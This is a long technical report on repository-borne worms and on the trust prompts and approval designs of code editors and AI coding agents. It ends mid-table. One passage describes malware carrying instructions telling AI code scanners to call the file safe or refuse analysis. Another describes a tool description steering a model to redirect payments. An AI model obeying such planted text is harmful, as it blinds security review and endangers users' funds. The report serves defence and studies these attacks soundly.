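GitHub's logs showed that the attacker had used a token created in January for GitHub's command-line tool. Florescu had wiped and reinstalled both of his laptops in May, but this did not cancel the token on GitHub's side. Two-factor authentication did not help because it protects logins, and a program with a token doesn't need to log in. Florescu suspects the worm stole the token through an infected TanStack dependency but could not confirm this. His npm tokens had already expired, so the worm could not publish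 infected versions of his packages.

GitHub suspended his account the morning after the attack and restored it four days later. During that time the malware remained available in his repositories, and he could not remove it.

### Microsoft's 73 repositories

On 5 June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Public evidence shows infection in far fewer of them, though many accounts, including Florescu's, say that the worm hit all 73. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) identifies a malicious commit in one of the 73, the repository for the Durable Task software. SafeDep's search found the worm's hooks there and in one of Microsoft's AI sample projects. The shutdown covered four Microsoft organizations on GitHub and even included documentation for Windows drivers. Its speed suggests an automated precaution.

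The Durable Task attack also relied on access the attackers had gained earlier. On 19 May, they had uploaded three malicious versions of the project's Python package. In June, according to Kurmi, they used the same contributor's account to add the worm to the source repository in a commit backdated to 2020.

Disabling the repositories stopped people from downloading any malware in them, but it also broke legitimate software. One repository contained a tool that many companies' automated builds fetch from GitHub to deploy programs to Azure, and those builds began failing worldwide. Microsoft said the repositories were restored after a review, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026).

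### Why existing checks failed

Developers tend to trust their own company's repositories. Fogel points out that they may accept the trust prompt for a colleague's project by reflex, unaware that someone has stolen the colleague's token. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* notes that the worm did not bypass the prompts in VS Code, Claude Code or Gemini CLI. People accepted them, or had trusted the folder before the malicious commit arrived. Staying in Restricted Mode protected VS Code users from the folder-open task.

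Valid build provenance also did not guarantee that a package was safe. A provenance attestation is a signed record of which repository and build process produced a package. GitHub's build service can give a running build a temporary identity that package registries and signing services accept. StepSecurity found that when Hades ran inside such a build, it could use this identity to publish infected packages with valid attestations. The signatures in the October attack on LiteLLM were also genuine.

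Unit 42 dates the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance of this kind to 11 May 2026. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool in August all had valid provenance. The Tensorlake release in October did too. OpenSourceMalware recommends that projects accept releases only from a specific build process on a protected branch. Three of the four SAP packages infected in April had instead been set to trust their whole repository. The stricter rule would not have been enough to protect TanStack, because the attackers took over its legitimate release process.

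Hades also targeted the language models that some security companies use to examine suspicious code. StepSecurity found instructions at the start of the malicious file for a model to ignore the code below and report the package as safe. Socket, cited by Fogel, found another passage designed to make a model refuse to analyse the file. These passages don't affect ordinary signature checks or a sandbox that observes what the program does, so Fogel recommends using those alongside a language model. The analyses don't report how often the passages worked.

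### Cleaning up without triggering more damage

Revoking stolen credentials is the usual first response to a theft, but with the Hades worm it could destroy the victim's files. Hades installed a background service that checked every minute, for up to 72 hours, whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the service tried to delete the user's home folder.

Fogel therefore recommends disconnecting the machine from the network, removing the worm's background services, and only then revoking the token. The attacker has a copy of the token and can use it from elsewhere in the meantime, so responders should revoke it as soon as the services are gone. Sonatype gives the same advice for the August version, although Yassin and Rapoport found that some of that version's code for reacting to revoked credentials was dormant. According to Cross and to Antipov's *Shai-Hulud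 прошёл через парадный вход* (2026), the Tensorlake version again threatened to delete the home folder. Removing the services first is safer when responders don't know which version they have.

Revoking one token may also not be enough. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* explains that GitHub can issue several tokens under a single authorization for an app, such as one per computer. Revoking one leaves the others valid, so a victim has to revoke the whole authorization. Florescu now uses short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. He also requires signed commits on protected branches, which would block unsigned forgeries like those in June.

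Repositories need a separate clean-up, and many owners did not finish it. On 11 June, SafeDep checked the 123 repositories it had listed six days earlier:

| State on 11 June 2026 | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still infected | 86 | 70% |
| Cleaned | 21 | 17% |
| Disabled, deleted or private | 16 | 13% |

A new search found the worm on 665 branches in 123 repositories, coincidentally the same number of repositories as before. The maintainers of MeterSphere, a software-testing platform, had cleaned the default branch of one repository but left the malware on three other branches. SafeDep found that all but three of 808 malicious commits used a real maintainer's name. SafeDep and Florescu therefore advise checking every branch for the malicious file itself, using a copy of the repository that no editor or agent has opened.

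Florescu removed the malicious commits from his branches' history instead of reverting them, because reverting would have left the malware available in the old version. He also asked GitHub to delete the remaining copies from its servers.

Companies can reinfect themselves with the worm through their own packages. The security company Sygnia worked with victims that had published infected packages and also used them internally, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026). Such a company could restart the infection by rebuilding a machine and reinstalling its usual packages. Sygnia advises victims to rebuild their release systems from trusted sources before restoring anything that depends on those systems.

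## What trust prompts authorize and whether they inform

Trust prompts didn't stop the Miasma worm, because developers accepted them. Accepting or rejecting such a prompt is often the only decision a person makes before a repository's code starts. The protection a prompt gives depends on whether people know what they are agreeing to and whether they stop to think about it.

### Workspace Trust in VS Code

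Before 2021, VS Code warned users about each danger separately. The Jupyter extension warned about code in notebooks, and ESLint, which checks JavaScript for mistakes, showed a dialog that blocked the editor. Microsoft compared this approach to "Whack-a-Mole", because each new danger needed another prompt and none of the prompts covered the whole project. Workspace Trust, introduced in version 1.57, replaced them with a single prompt asking whether the user trusts the folder's authors. It relies on the user, who may know where the code came from, because VS Code can't tell whether code is malicious.

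Microsoft first tried an unobtrusive trust prompt in VS Code. Folders opened in Restricted Mode with small icons as a reminder, and VS Code asked for trust only when a feature needed it. In tests, people ignored the notification and few granted trust. Participants in user studies thought they had broken something and spent their time troubleshooting. Microsoft therefore switched to a large dialog that appeared as soon as a folder opened.

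In June 2026, Visual Studio Code went back to a less intrusive design. Version 1.126 opens new folders in Restricted Mode and shows only a banner (Visual Studio Code, 2026). Users who ignore the banner stay protected, though some features may not work, whereas clicking through a dialog without paying attention may let the project run code. The same release removed a button for trusting the parent folder because users could easily mistake it for the ordinary trust button.

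Restricted Mode disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, extensions and some of the project's settings. It restricts the terminal because a shell can run code from the current folder when it starts. Microsoft says Restricted Mode can't stop a malicious extension that the user has already installed.

Cursor is based on VS Code but ships with Workspace Trust turned off. Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* reports a complaint about this from November 2023, to which a maintainer replied that users could turn the feature on. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed that, because of this default, a folder-open task in a malicious repository could run without any prompt as soon as someone opened the folder in Cursor. Cursor again replied that users could enable Workspace Trust, and promised new security guidance. The Oasis Security article,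 updated on 1 May 2026, still describes the feature as off by default.

With Cursor's default, users avoid an unpopular dialog but also lose Restricted Mode. Someone who only wants to read an unfamiliar project has to find the setting first to get that protection.

### The four prompts in TrustFall

Coding agents adopted trust prompts too. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes Anthropic's prompt as similar to VS Code's. In May 2026, Utevsky's *TrustFall*, written for Adversa AI, compared the prompts of four command-line agents. All four started a project's MCP servers once the user accepted the prompt, and accepting was the preselected answer, so the user only had to press Enter.

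| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | By name | Trust |

Gemini CLI gave users the most information. Its prompt lists the project's servers and, according to Google, also its custom commands, hooks, skills and any settings that override the user's own. The server list can alert someone who didn't expect the project to start any, but the repository's author chooses the names and can call a malicious server "linter". Google's documentation says the whole feature is off by default, so users see the list only if they enable it. The prompt in Vibe, a coding agent from Mistral, lists the configuration files it has found but doesn't analyse them, and Mistral tells users to review the files themselves.

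Claude Code's trust prompt gave more information before version 2.1. It warned that the project's MCP configuration could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP servers disabled. Utevsky tested version 2.1.129, whose prompt asks whether the user created or trusts the project and states that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Utevsky objects that "here" is misleading, because an MCP server isn't confined to the project's folder.

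The test repository bypassed Claude Code's separate approval prompt for MCP servers with the same advance-approval settings that Donenfeld and Vanunu had used in 2025. Since Anthropic's fix that year, these settings take effect only after the user accepts the trust prompt, but they can still suppress the approval prompt, where the user would have learned about the server.

### Settings that a project may not change

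Utevsky also argues that Claude Code guards some risky settings much more carefully than others. It ignores several settings if they come from a project. It also shows an additional red warning for bypass mode, in which Claude Code stops asking for permission before the model acts.

| What the project's settings request | How Claude Code responds |
|---|---|
| Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the model's actions | Ignores the request |
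| A different folder for the agent's memory | Ignores the request |
| No warning before bypass mode | Ignores the request |
| Bypass mode | Shows a red warning with "No, exit" selected |
| Advance approval of MCP servers | Applies it once the user trusts the folder |
| Advance approval of particular tool calls | Applies it once the user trusts the folder |

Utevsky considers the advance approval of servers more dangerous than bypass mode. In bypass mode, a harmful command runs only if the model issues it, but a server's code runs as soon as the server starts. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the program, and that the red warning adds a layer of defence to one part but does not show that the other lacks a boundary.

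Utevsky is right about the immediate danger from a repository's author, but bypass mode also exposes the user to other attackers, such as the author of a web page that the model reads later in the session. This added risk is a good reason to warn about bypass mode, but it doesn't justify starting servers without a warning.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes a flaw that let a repository bypass Claude Code's trust prompt. Before version 2.1.53, Claude Code read the permission mode from the repository's settings before determining whether to show the prompt. If those settings specified bypass mode, Claude Code skipped the prompt and put the user in that mode. The entry, published in March, rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10.

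Sonar also found two ways for a project to run code before the user had answered the prompt. Anthropic fixed both in version 2.0.71. Intruder lists another flaw, in versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, that let a malicious repository pass itself off as part of a folder the user already trusted. Claude Code would then run the repository's hooks immediately. The attacker had to know or guess the location of such a folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

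Utevsky criticizes Anthropic for repeatedly fixing individual settings without reviewing every setting that a project can supply. Such a review would also have to cover the developer's local project settings file, which Claude Code gives priority over the shared one. A repository can include the local file, so if Anthropic barred a setting only from the shared file, an attacker could put it in the local one.

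### Build servers that show no prompt

When an automated build system starts an agent, it has no terminal to show a trust dialog and nobody to answer one. In that case, Claude Code loads the project's configuration without asking. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation listed one exception, an option that runs Claude Code in a separate working copy of the repository.

Anthropic's official tool for running Claude Code on GitHub's build service enables the project's MCP servers automatically, so a malicious repository doesn't need to include the settings that approve them. Utevsky demonstrated this in a test repository with a planted secret. Within seconds of the build starting, the MCP server sent the build machine's environment variables, including the secret, to an address the researchers controlled.

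The danger is greatest when a team runs the agent on pull requests from outsiders, because a stranger then supplies the configuration. Utevsky advises teams to run Claude Code only on code that someone has reviewed, to keep production credentials off the machines that run it, and to require human approval for any change to a project's server definitions. According to HostTracker, cloud sessions and programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK also load project servers without showing a prompt. The risk is lower in cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, because each runs in an isolated virtual machine.

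Google's Gemini CLI used to handle unattended runs in much the same way, but Google treated this as a vulnerability. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reports that the tool automatically trusted the folder in such runs, so malicious environment variables in a project could execute code. The advisory gives the maximum severity score of 10.0, but it also covers a second flaw that let the agent run shell commands outside a list of permitted ones. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the vulnerability as CVE-2026-12537. Since version 0.39.1, released in April 2026, operators have had to trust a folder explicitly before Gemini CLI loads the folder's configuration in an unattended run. Google warned that this change would disrupt some existing build processes.

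Anthropic's view that accepting the prompt counts as consent is hardest to apply to these runs, because nobody has accepted anything. The closest equivalent is someone's decision to set up the build process, which may have come long before an outsider submitted the configuration.

### Whether accepting the prompt is consent

Anthropic declined Utevsky's report as outside its threat model, the attacks it designs the program to prevent. In its view, the trust prompt is the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, and a user who accepts the prompt consents to all of it. It therefore considers code execution a vulnerability only if it happens before the user accepts, and intended behavior after that. Anthropic did not respond to a request for further comment, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

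Utevsky accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary there, but objects that people can't give informed consent if the prompt doesn't tell them what will run. A reasonable user might take "trust this folder" to mean that the code inside is safe to work on, without realizing that programs will start immediately and can read files outside the folder.

There is a good case for Anthropic's rule. It is simple and gives engineers a clear test for whether a reported behaviour is a flaw. It also fits how developers work. Microsoft wrote in 2021 that contributing to a project requires trusting its authors, because ordinary work on the project runs their code.

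But Anthropic has also classed an unclear prompt as a vulnerability, in its 2025 advisory on the hook flaw, as GitLab records. The current prompt mentions executing files, so it addresses that complaint. It still contains less information about MCP servers than the version it replaced, and the 2025 advisory makes it difficult to argue that such details don't matter.

Before starting the agent, a careful user could open the repository's settings files in a plain text viewer. The attack in Utevsky's study needed only two short files. Understanding settings files is harder than opening them, because a server definition may contain an entire program in one line, point to a script or download a package with hundreds of dependencies. Anthropic adds that a project's server file doesn't show every server a session can load, because plugins and settings outside the repository can add others.

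Few people could check all of that code before every session, but finding out that a project will start a program, and with what command, is much easier. The agent already has to read this information to start the program, so showing it to the user would take little extra work. This is the strongest point in Utevsky's favour, because it doesn't assume that users can recognize malicious code. A developer who expected a library of table components might be suspicious of any program that starts with the session.

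Claude Code's question also works poorly when a trusted colleague's repository has been compromised. After Miasma infected Florescu's repositories in June 2026, he could truthfully have answered that he created the projects, and his colleagues could have answered that they trusted them. Either answer would have let the worm run. VS Code's question about the authors has the same weakness, because trustworthy authors can have their credentials stolen.

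A list of programs would have given these people a chance to notice something unfamiliar, but it would have helped mainly those cloning the repository for the first time. Someone who had already trusted the folder would not have seen Anthropic's prompt again.

### How often people approve requests

A second prompt about MCP servers would protect users only if they read it, and Anthropic's figures give reason to doubt that they would. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledged in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue.

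A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9% of all commands.

A test with known dangerous commands is therefore more informative. Hyrax reports the results of one that Anthropic ran:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | Share |
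|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 | 89% |

The testers also became less careful over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify making auto mode the default. Testers may also be less cautious than developers protecting their own machines. But even a smaller gap would support the conclusion that people are unreliable at catching rare dangerous commands in a long series of requests.

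Auto mode's classifier doesn't check MCP servers that Claude Code starts automatically, so answering the trust prompt can be one of the few security decisions the user still makes.

Results for permission prompts may not carry over to trust prompts, which appear once per folder rather than many times an hour. Utevsky writes that developers click through trust prompts dozens of times a week but gives no measurements. Hyrax reports another of Anthropic's figures, that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it begins a task. This suggests that people respond differently to less routine requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect disagreement about the approach rather than concern about security, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex.

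This suggests that a second prompt would work best if it appeared rarely and told the user something specific. It would need to appear only for projects that start programs, and these seem to be a small minority. In the survey by Galster and colleagues, about 9% of GitHub projects configured an agent, and at most a fifth of each tool's repositories defined MCP servers. For any one tool, a prompt about servers would therefore appear in at most about

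9% × 1/5 = 1.8%

of the projects. The share may be higher in companies whose teams use agents heavily, and it will grow if more projects adopt MCP. A separate question for each server, which Utevsky also recommends, would interrupt those users more. Showing all the commands on one screen would give them the same information with a single interruption.

If agent vendors added separate prompts for servers, hooks and skills, they could repeat the mistake Microsoft made before Workspace Trust.

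### What the vendors have changed

People often accept the preselected answer, so defaulting to "no" can protect them even if they don't read the prompt. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI v0.147.0* that the trust prompt in OpenAI's Codex now defaults to "no", and that a user who declines can continue without the project's settings, hooks, rules, skills or MCP servers.

Adversa AI did not test Codex. Vaughan argued in *The TrustFall Vulnerability* (May 2026) that Codex was unaffected, partly because it has no setting that approves all of a project's servers at once and partly because it runs commands in a sandbox. A later test by Datadog Security Labs contradicts his conclusion. Codex had no separate approval step for a project's server, so no setting was needed to skip it. The sandbox applies to commands that the agent runs, which did not include the server.

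The code editor Zed made a similar change in December 2025. It now opens each new project in a restricted mode and doesn't apply its settings or start its MCP servers until the user chooses to trust the project.

| Product | What happens when someone opens an unfamiliar project | As of |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | It opens in Restricted Mode with a banner | June 2026 |
| Zed | It opens in a restricted mode | December 2025 |
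| Codex | A prompt appears with "no" as the default | August 2026 |
| Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Cursor CLI | A prompt appears with trust selected | May 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | A prompt appears with trust selected, if the feature is on | May 2026 |
| Cursor's editor | No prompt appears, and folder-open tasks can run | May 2026 |

In November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a folder added to a session can register plugin marketplaces only after the user accepts a trust prompt for that folder. A project's settings also can't turn one of auto mode's checks back on if the user has turned it off elsewhere. On Windows, Claude Code now ignores certain unsafe locations when it looks for programs such as Git, which should make it harder for a repository to substitute its own program. None of these changes prevents a project from approving its own MCP servers. As of May 2026, Vaughan had found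 no public replies to the study from Google, Cursor or GitHub.

Claude Code users can protect themselves without waiting for the trust prompt to change. Managed settings override all other settings, so an administrator can use them to stop projects from approving their own servers. Individual developers can install the same settings file on their own machines. But Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that his company has rarely seen organizations use managed settings this way.

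## How platforms could make activation explicit and auditable

A clearer trust prompt would tell people more, but one answer would still cover every program in a folder, including those that arrive later. The attacks and flaws described so far point to seven requirements for a better design:

1. Nothing from an extension runs before someone has decided that it may.
2. The decision names what will run, when, and with which permissions.
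3. A repository cannot approve its own contents.
4. An approval lapses when the approved content changes.
5. If nobody answers, the extension stays off.
6. Unattended runs follow a policy that someone fixed in advance.
7. Every activation leaves a record.

Each requirement has an existing tool that meets it at least in part, usually for only one kind of extension. The oldest example is direnv, a command-line tool that sets a project's environment variables when the user enters its folder.

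| Requirement | Existing implementation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing runs before a decision | direnv blocks a new project file until the user allows it | Users can exempt whole folders |
| The decision names what will run | MCP's rules for one-click installation require clients to show the exact command | They don't cover servers that arrive with a repository |
| No self-approval | Claude Code ignores some risky settings if they come from a project | It still accepts a project's advance approval of its own MCP servers |
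| Approval lapses after a change | Codex stores a hash of each approved hook | The hash leaves out any script that the hook runs |
| Refusal is the default | npm 12 blocks dependencies' install scripts | One command approves all pending scripts |
| A fixed policy for unattended runs | Gemini CLI loads a project's configuration only if the operator has trusted the folder | That trust covers everything in the folder |
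| A record of each activation | npm writes approvals to a file that the team commits | The file doesn't show whether a script ran |

npm's file also conflicts with the rule against self-approval, because a stranger's repository can arrive with the approvals already filled in. A platform could treat such a list as a suggestion and store the user's own answers outside the repository. Utevsky proposes a similar rule for Claude Code: it would accept advance approval of servers and tool calls only from user settings, managed settings or command-line options. Teams could still share a server's definition, but each developer would opt in once.

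### Official guidance

Rules of this kind predate coding agents. Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, includes a policy of blocking all software that an organization hasn't authorized. Another control requires a valid signature before the organization installs components it specifies. These controls are too coarse for agent extensions if an organization applies them only to whole programs. For example, a list that permits Node.js doesn't distinguish an approved MCP server from a malicious script, because both run inside Node.js.

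Newer guidance addresses agents directly. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which includes supply chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution. The MCP guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, covers human approval, logging and managing servers over their lifetime.

### Approval tied to content

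A direnv project file, .envrc, is a shell script, so loading it runs code. According to direnv's *unclutter your .profile*, the tool blocks new files because otherwise any downloaded repository could erase the user's hard drive as soon as the user entered its folder. The user reads the file and runs a command to allow it, and direnv blocks it again if it changes. Changes made through direnv's own edit command don't need separate approval, which avoids needless prompts.

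A .envrc file can also load other files. direnv's manual warns that the security check doesn't cover files loaded in the usual way, so someone could change one without cancelling the approval. Since version 2.38, a .envrc file can list other files that the approval should cover, and the user has to allow the project again if anyone modifies or removes one. For the package manager pixi, direnv automatically lists the project's manifest and lockfile, because they can define scripts that run when the environment loads. direnv can also load a script from a web address, but only if the .envrc file includes the script's hash.

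The general problem is to cover everything that matters. Let *F(x)* be the set of files that can affect what runs when extension *x* is activated, and *C* the set of files that the approval covers. An attacker can then use any file in

*F(x)* \ *C*

without triggering a new decision. direnv's list makes *C* larger, but its completeness depends on whoever writes the .envrc file. Users can also undo the protection by marking a folder as trusted whatever it contains. The manual warns that anyone who can write to such a folder, including collaborators on the project, can then run code on the user's computer.

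Mindgard's proposal for coding agents would build *C* automatically from the settings files and everything they refer to. It would also report added and deleted files, and if the user refused a change, the agent would not start the affected program. The hard part is finding every reference, because a program can read a path from a settings file or build one while running, and a scan of the definition may miss both.

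### Signed definitions

A hash shows that content has changed but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that publishers sign the definitions of their MCP tools. The signed definition includes the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and required permissions. The client then handles each definition as follows:

1. It checks the signature against the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
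2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version is the same but the content hash differs, it reports the change and asks again.
5. If the version is older, a policy decides whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.

This would stop an impostor from copying a well-known tool's name and description, if the client has the right public key. It would also catch changes to a description the user has already approved, but it would not reliably catch changes to the code behind that description. In one of the paper's examples, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number while its operator changes the server's code to search the user's documents. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the server's interface to the definition, but the operator could make this change without altering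 the interface. They provide a prototype but no measurements of security or speed, and they list key management, delays and the design of approval prompts as open problems.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes signatures for skills. Each signature covers a manifest, the skill's instructions and the scripts they refer to, including files that a hash of the definition alone would not cover. The agent program would refuse to load a skill whose signature didn't verify. It would also reject an older signed version once it had encountered a newer one, so an attacker couldn't bring back a version with a known flaw.

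The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM produced a malicious release with a valid signature, so a signature can't replace a decision about what the code may do. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a harmless case in which a skill declared that it would fetch web pages and read from a cache folder, but an automated check of its script found that it also wrote to the folder. A review of the skill's signature and declared permissions could have missed the write. The proposed remedy was to declare the write or change the script.

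### Permission manifests

An approval prompt can list an extension's permissions only if someone has written them down. Skills have no standard way to declare permissions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports four separate proposals in the skill standard's repository to add fields for things like credentials and access to environment variables. It also reviews earlier research on Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills, which found that developers ask for more permissions than they need. A standard vocabulary would therefore make requests visible, but it wouldn't stop developers from asking for too much.

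A declaration also does nothing unless the host program enforces it. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) tested a skill with and without a field listing the tools it was allowed to use. When the host had no approval step, the agent's shell changed a protected file in both cases. When the host had one, it prompted the user for approval in both cases. In Claude Code, by contrast, the same field removes permission prompts. A skill's author therefore can't predict what the declaration will do without knowing which program will load it.

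*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests a manifest system for MCP servers. Each manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files or making network connections. Before the server starts, the user turns these into specific permissions, such as reading one folder or contacting one address. If the agent requests a permission outside the manifest, the system stops the run.

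The researchers used a language model to write manifests for 296 popular servers. The manifests show how much access these servers need:

| Capability | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Make outgoing network connections | 83.1% |
| Read environment variables | 79.6% |
| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |

Most servers need the same access that a thief would want, so users learn more from the specific permissions than from the general list. One developer who reviewed a generated manifest objected that it let the server read any environment variable, rather than only the ones it used.

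Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the generated manifests were correct according to the servers' developers. They had asked the developers of 96 servers, and 71 didn't respond. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it. The accuracy figure is therefore

17 / (17 + 4) ≈ 81%,

which is a small sample, and developers who reply may differ from those who don't. A comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers gives stronger evidence. The generated manifests agreed with these on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. Of the 29 errors, 23 were missing capabilities, which would stop part of a server from working, and only 6 would have given a server more access than it needed. A developer could use such a draft as a starting point.

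Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, designed a manifest system for skills. It refuses any action that nobody has authorized, and for sensitive actions the user can approve once, approve for the session or refuse. The system's list of permissions covered 99.93% of the protected objects that the researchers found in 1,260 public skills. They then tested it against skills with planted instructions:

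| Planted instructions | Success rate without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Blended into the skill's subject | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Obvious | 36.7% | 18.0% |

About one attack in five still succeeded. SkillGuard also used 24.7% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on average, and agents completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks in Codex. When a skill uses the shell, SkillGuard uses a small model-based agent to work out which permissions the command needs, so part of its protection depends on a model's judgement. Pan and colleagues found that some high-risk permissions were too broad and suggest replacing them with lists of specific permitted actions.

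### Sandboxing after a wrong decision

People will sometimes approve malicious extensions, and a sandbox limits what those extensions can do. AgentBound runs each server in a container, an isolated environment that includes only the files, environment variables and network addresses that the user has permitted. Bühler and colleagues demonstrated this with a server designed to steal a private SSH key. Without the container, the server read the key and sent it out. With network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key.

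They also tested AgentBound on 14 malicious servers from two public collections. It stopped eight and partly stopped a ninth. The other five acted within their permissions or targeted the model instead of the machine. One was a clock whose tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. The sandbox didn't block the clock because it needed no forbidden file or connection.

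Containers added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to each later operation. A developer would hardly notice this delay next to the time a model takes to respond.

AgentBound has limits as a general defence. It covers MCP servers but not hooks, skill commands or the agent program. It installs a server's package before it applies the network restrictions, so those restrictions don't cover the package's install scripts. Its protection also depends on Docker, the software that runs the containers, having no exploitable flaws.

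More precise permissions can't solve every problem either. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested systems that authorize each tool call separately. Strict rules sometimes blocked legitimate variations of a request. The rules also couldn't detect sensitive information that the agent sent as ordinary text to a permitted destination. For example, a server allowed to contact a company's chat system can leak a password there without exceeding its permissions.

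A sandbox also has to keep the agent from writing files that later run outside the sandbox, such as the editor tasks Docker warns about. A platform could make settings files read-only inside the sandbox, or require approval for any change to them, as it would for a new extension.

### Administrator controls

Organizations can make some of these decisions centrally. According to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, an organization's Claude Code administrators can block most hooks, turn off skill commands, and restrict MCP servers and permission rules to the organization's own lists. Blocking hooks does not stop those from managed settings or from plugins that the administrators have force-enabled.

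These policies may not reach every session. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes four ways to deliver them, including a web console, device management software and a file on each machine. If more than one applies, Claude Code by default follows the highest-ranked source and ignores most of the others' settings without warning. An administrator who had blocked project hooks through a file could lose that protection when a colleague set an unrelated policy in the web console. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can set Claude Code to combine the sources instead. A status command shows which source is in use.

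| Type of session | Web console policy | Policy on the user's device |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Applies | Applies |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Applies | Does not apply |
| Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent) on the user's machine | Does not apply | Applies by default |
| Cowork on Anthropic's machines | Does not apply | Does not apply |

In the first row, both kinds of policy can reach the session, but the ranking rule determines which one Claude Code uses. Adi concludes in *Claude Code admin controls* that these settings are useful but not a hard security boundary, and recommends protecting credentials and machines separately.

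Unattended runs need such a policy most, and it has to be stored where the code under review can't change it. If a build server reads its rules from a pull request, whoever wrote the pull request controls those rules. GitHub's build service, which Mindgard cites, offers a partial model. A maintainer may have to approve a run before it processes an outsider's contribution. This meets the requirement for a decision, but the maintainer may still miss a changed server definition.

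*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a more exact form of advance permission, called a mandate. A person signs a statement that names one agent credential, the services and actions it may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. They sign with the technology behind passkeys, which normally requires a person to unlock a device. A platform could require the same kind of signature to approve extensions. This would prevent an agent with shell access from approving its own extensions, which it could do with a simple approval command.

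### A worked example

Consider a harmless project that draws charts of weather data. It contains five items that can affect what runs:

- A dependency with an install script that compiles a drawing component.
- A session-start hook that runs a script in the repository to check tool versions.
- A local MCP server that searches the project's documentation.
- A skill for writing release notes, with a command that lists recent changes before the model reads the skill.
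- An environment setting that tells the project's tools where to store temporary files.

Suppose the repository also includes an npm approval for the install script and a setting that approves the MCP server. Under folder trust, a developer who joins the project makes one decision, and all five items become active at the points where they normally run. Per-item approval takes five decisions. The agent can show four on one screen when the folder opens, and the package manager prompts for approval of the install script later, so the developer is interrupted twice.

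A colleague then changes the hook to run a different command. With folder trust, the new command runs at the next session without a new decision. Per-item approval requires a new decision about the hook but keeps the other four approvals valid. For this, the platform must hash each item separately. In Claude Code, hooks and environment settings can be in the same file, so if the platform hashed the whole file, changing the hook would also cancel the approval of the temporary folder.

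Next, the colleague edits the version-checking script but doesn't change the hook's definition. If the approval covers only the definition, its hash still matches and the edited script runs without a new approval prompt. Codex's hook review still has this gap.

| Event | Decisions under folder trust | Per-item approval of definitions | Per-item approval of definitions and scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
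| The developer joins the project | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A colleague changes the hook's command | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A colleague edits the script that the hook runs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A colleague edits the project's description | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total decisions | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Changes to code that ran without a decision | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column still doesn't give complete protection, because the version-checking script might load a second file, which the approval would also have to cover. A sandbox could help by letting the hook read only the approved files in the repository. If the script needed an unapproved file, it would fail with an error instead of running unreviewed code. The agent program should also run a saved copy of the approved files, so that nobody can replace them between the check and the launch.

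### What an activation record should contain

After the Miasma worm spread, its victims needed to know which machines had run it, which commit it ran from, and which credentials it could have reached. A good activation record would contain this information. The table shows the record for the example project's hook after the developer approves its new command.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
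|---|---|---|
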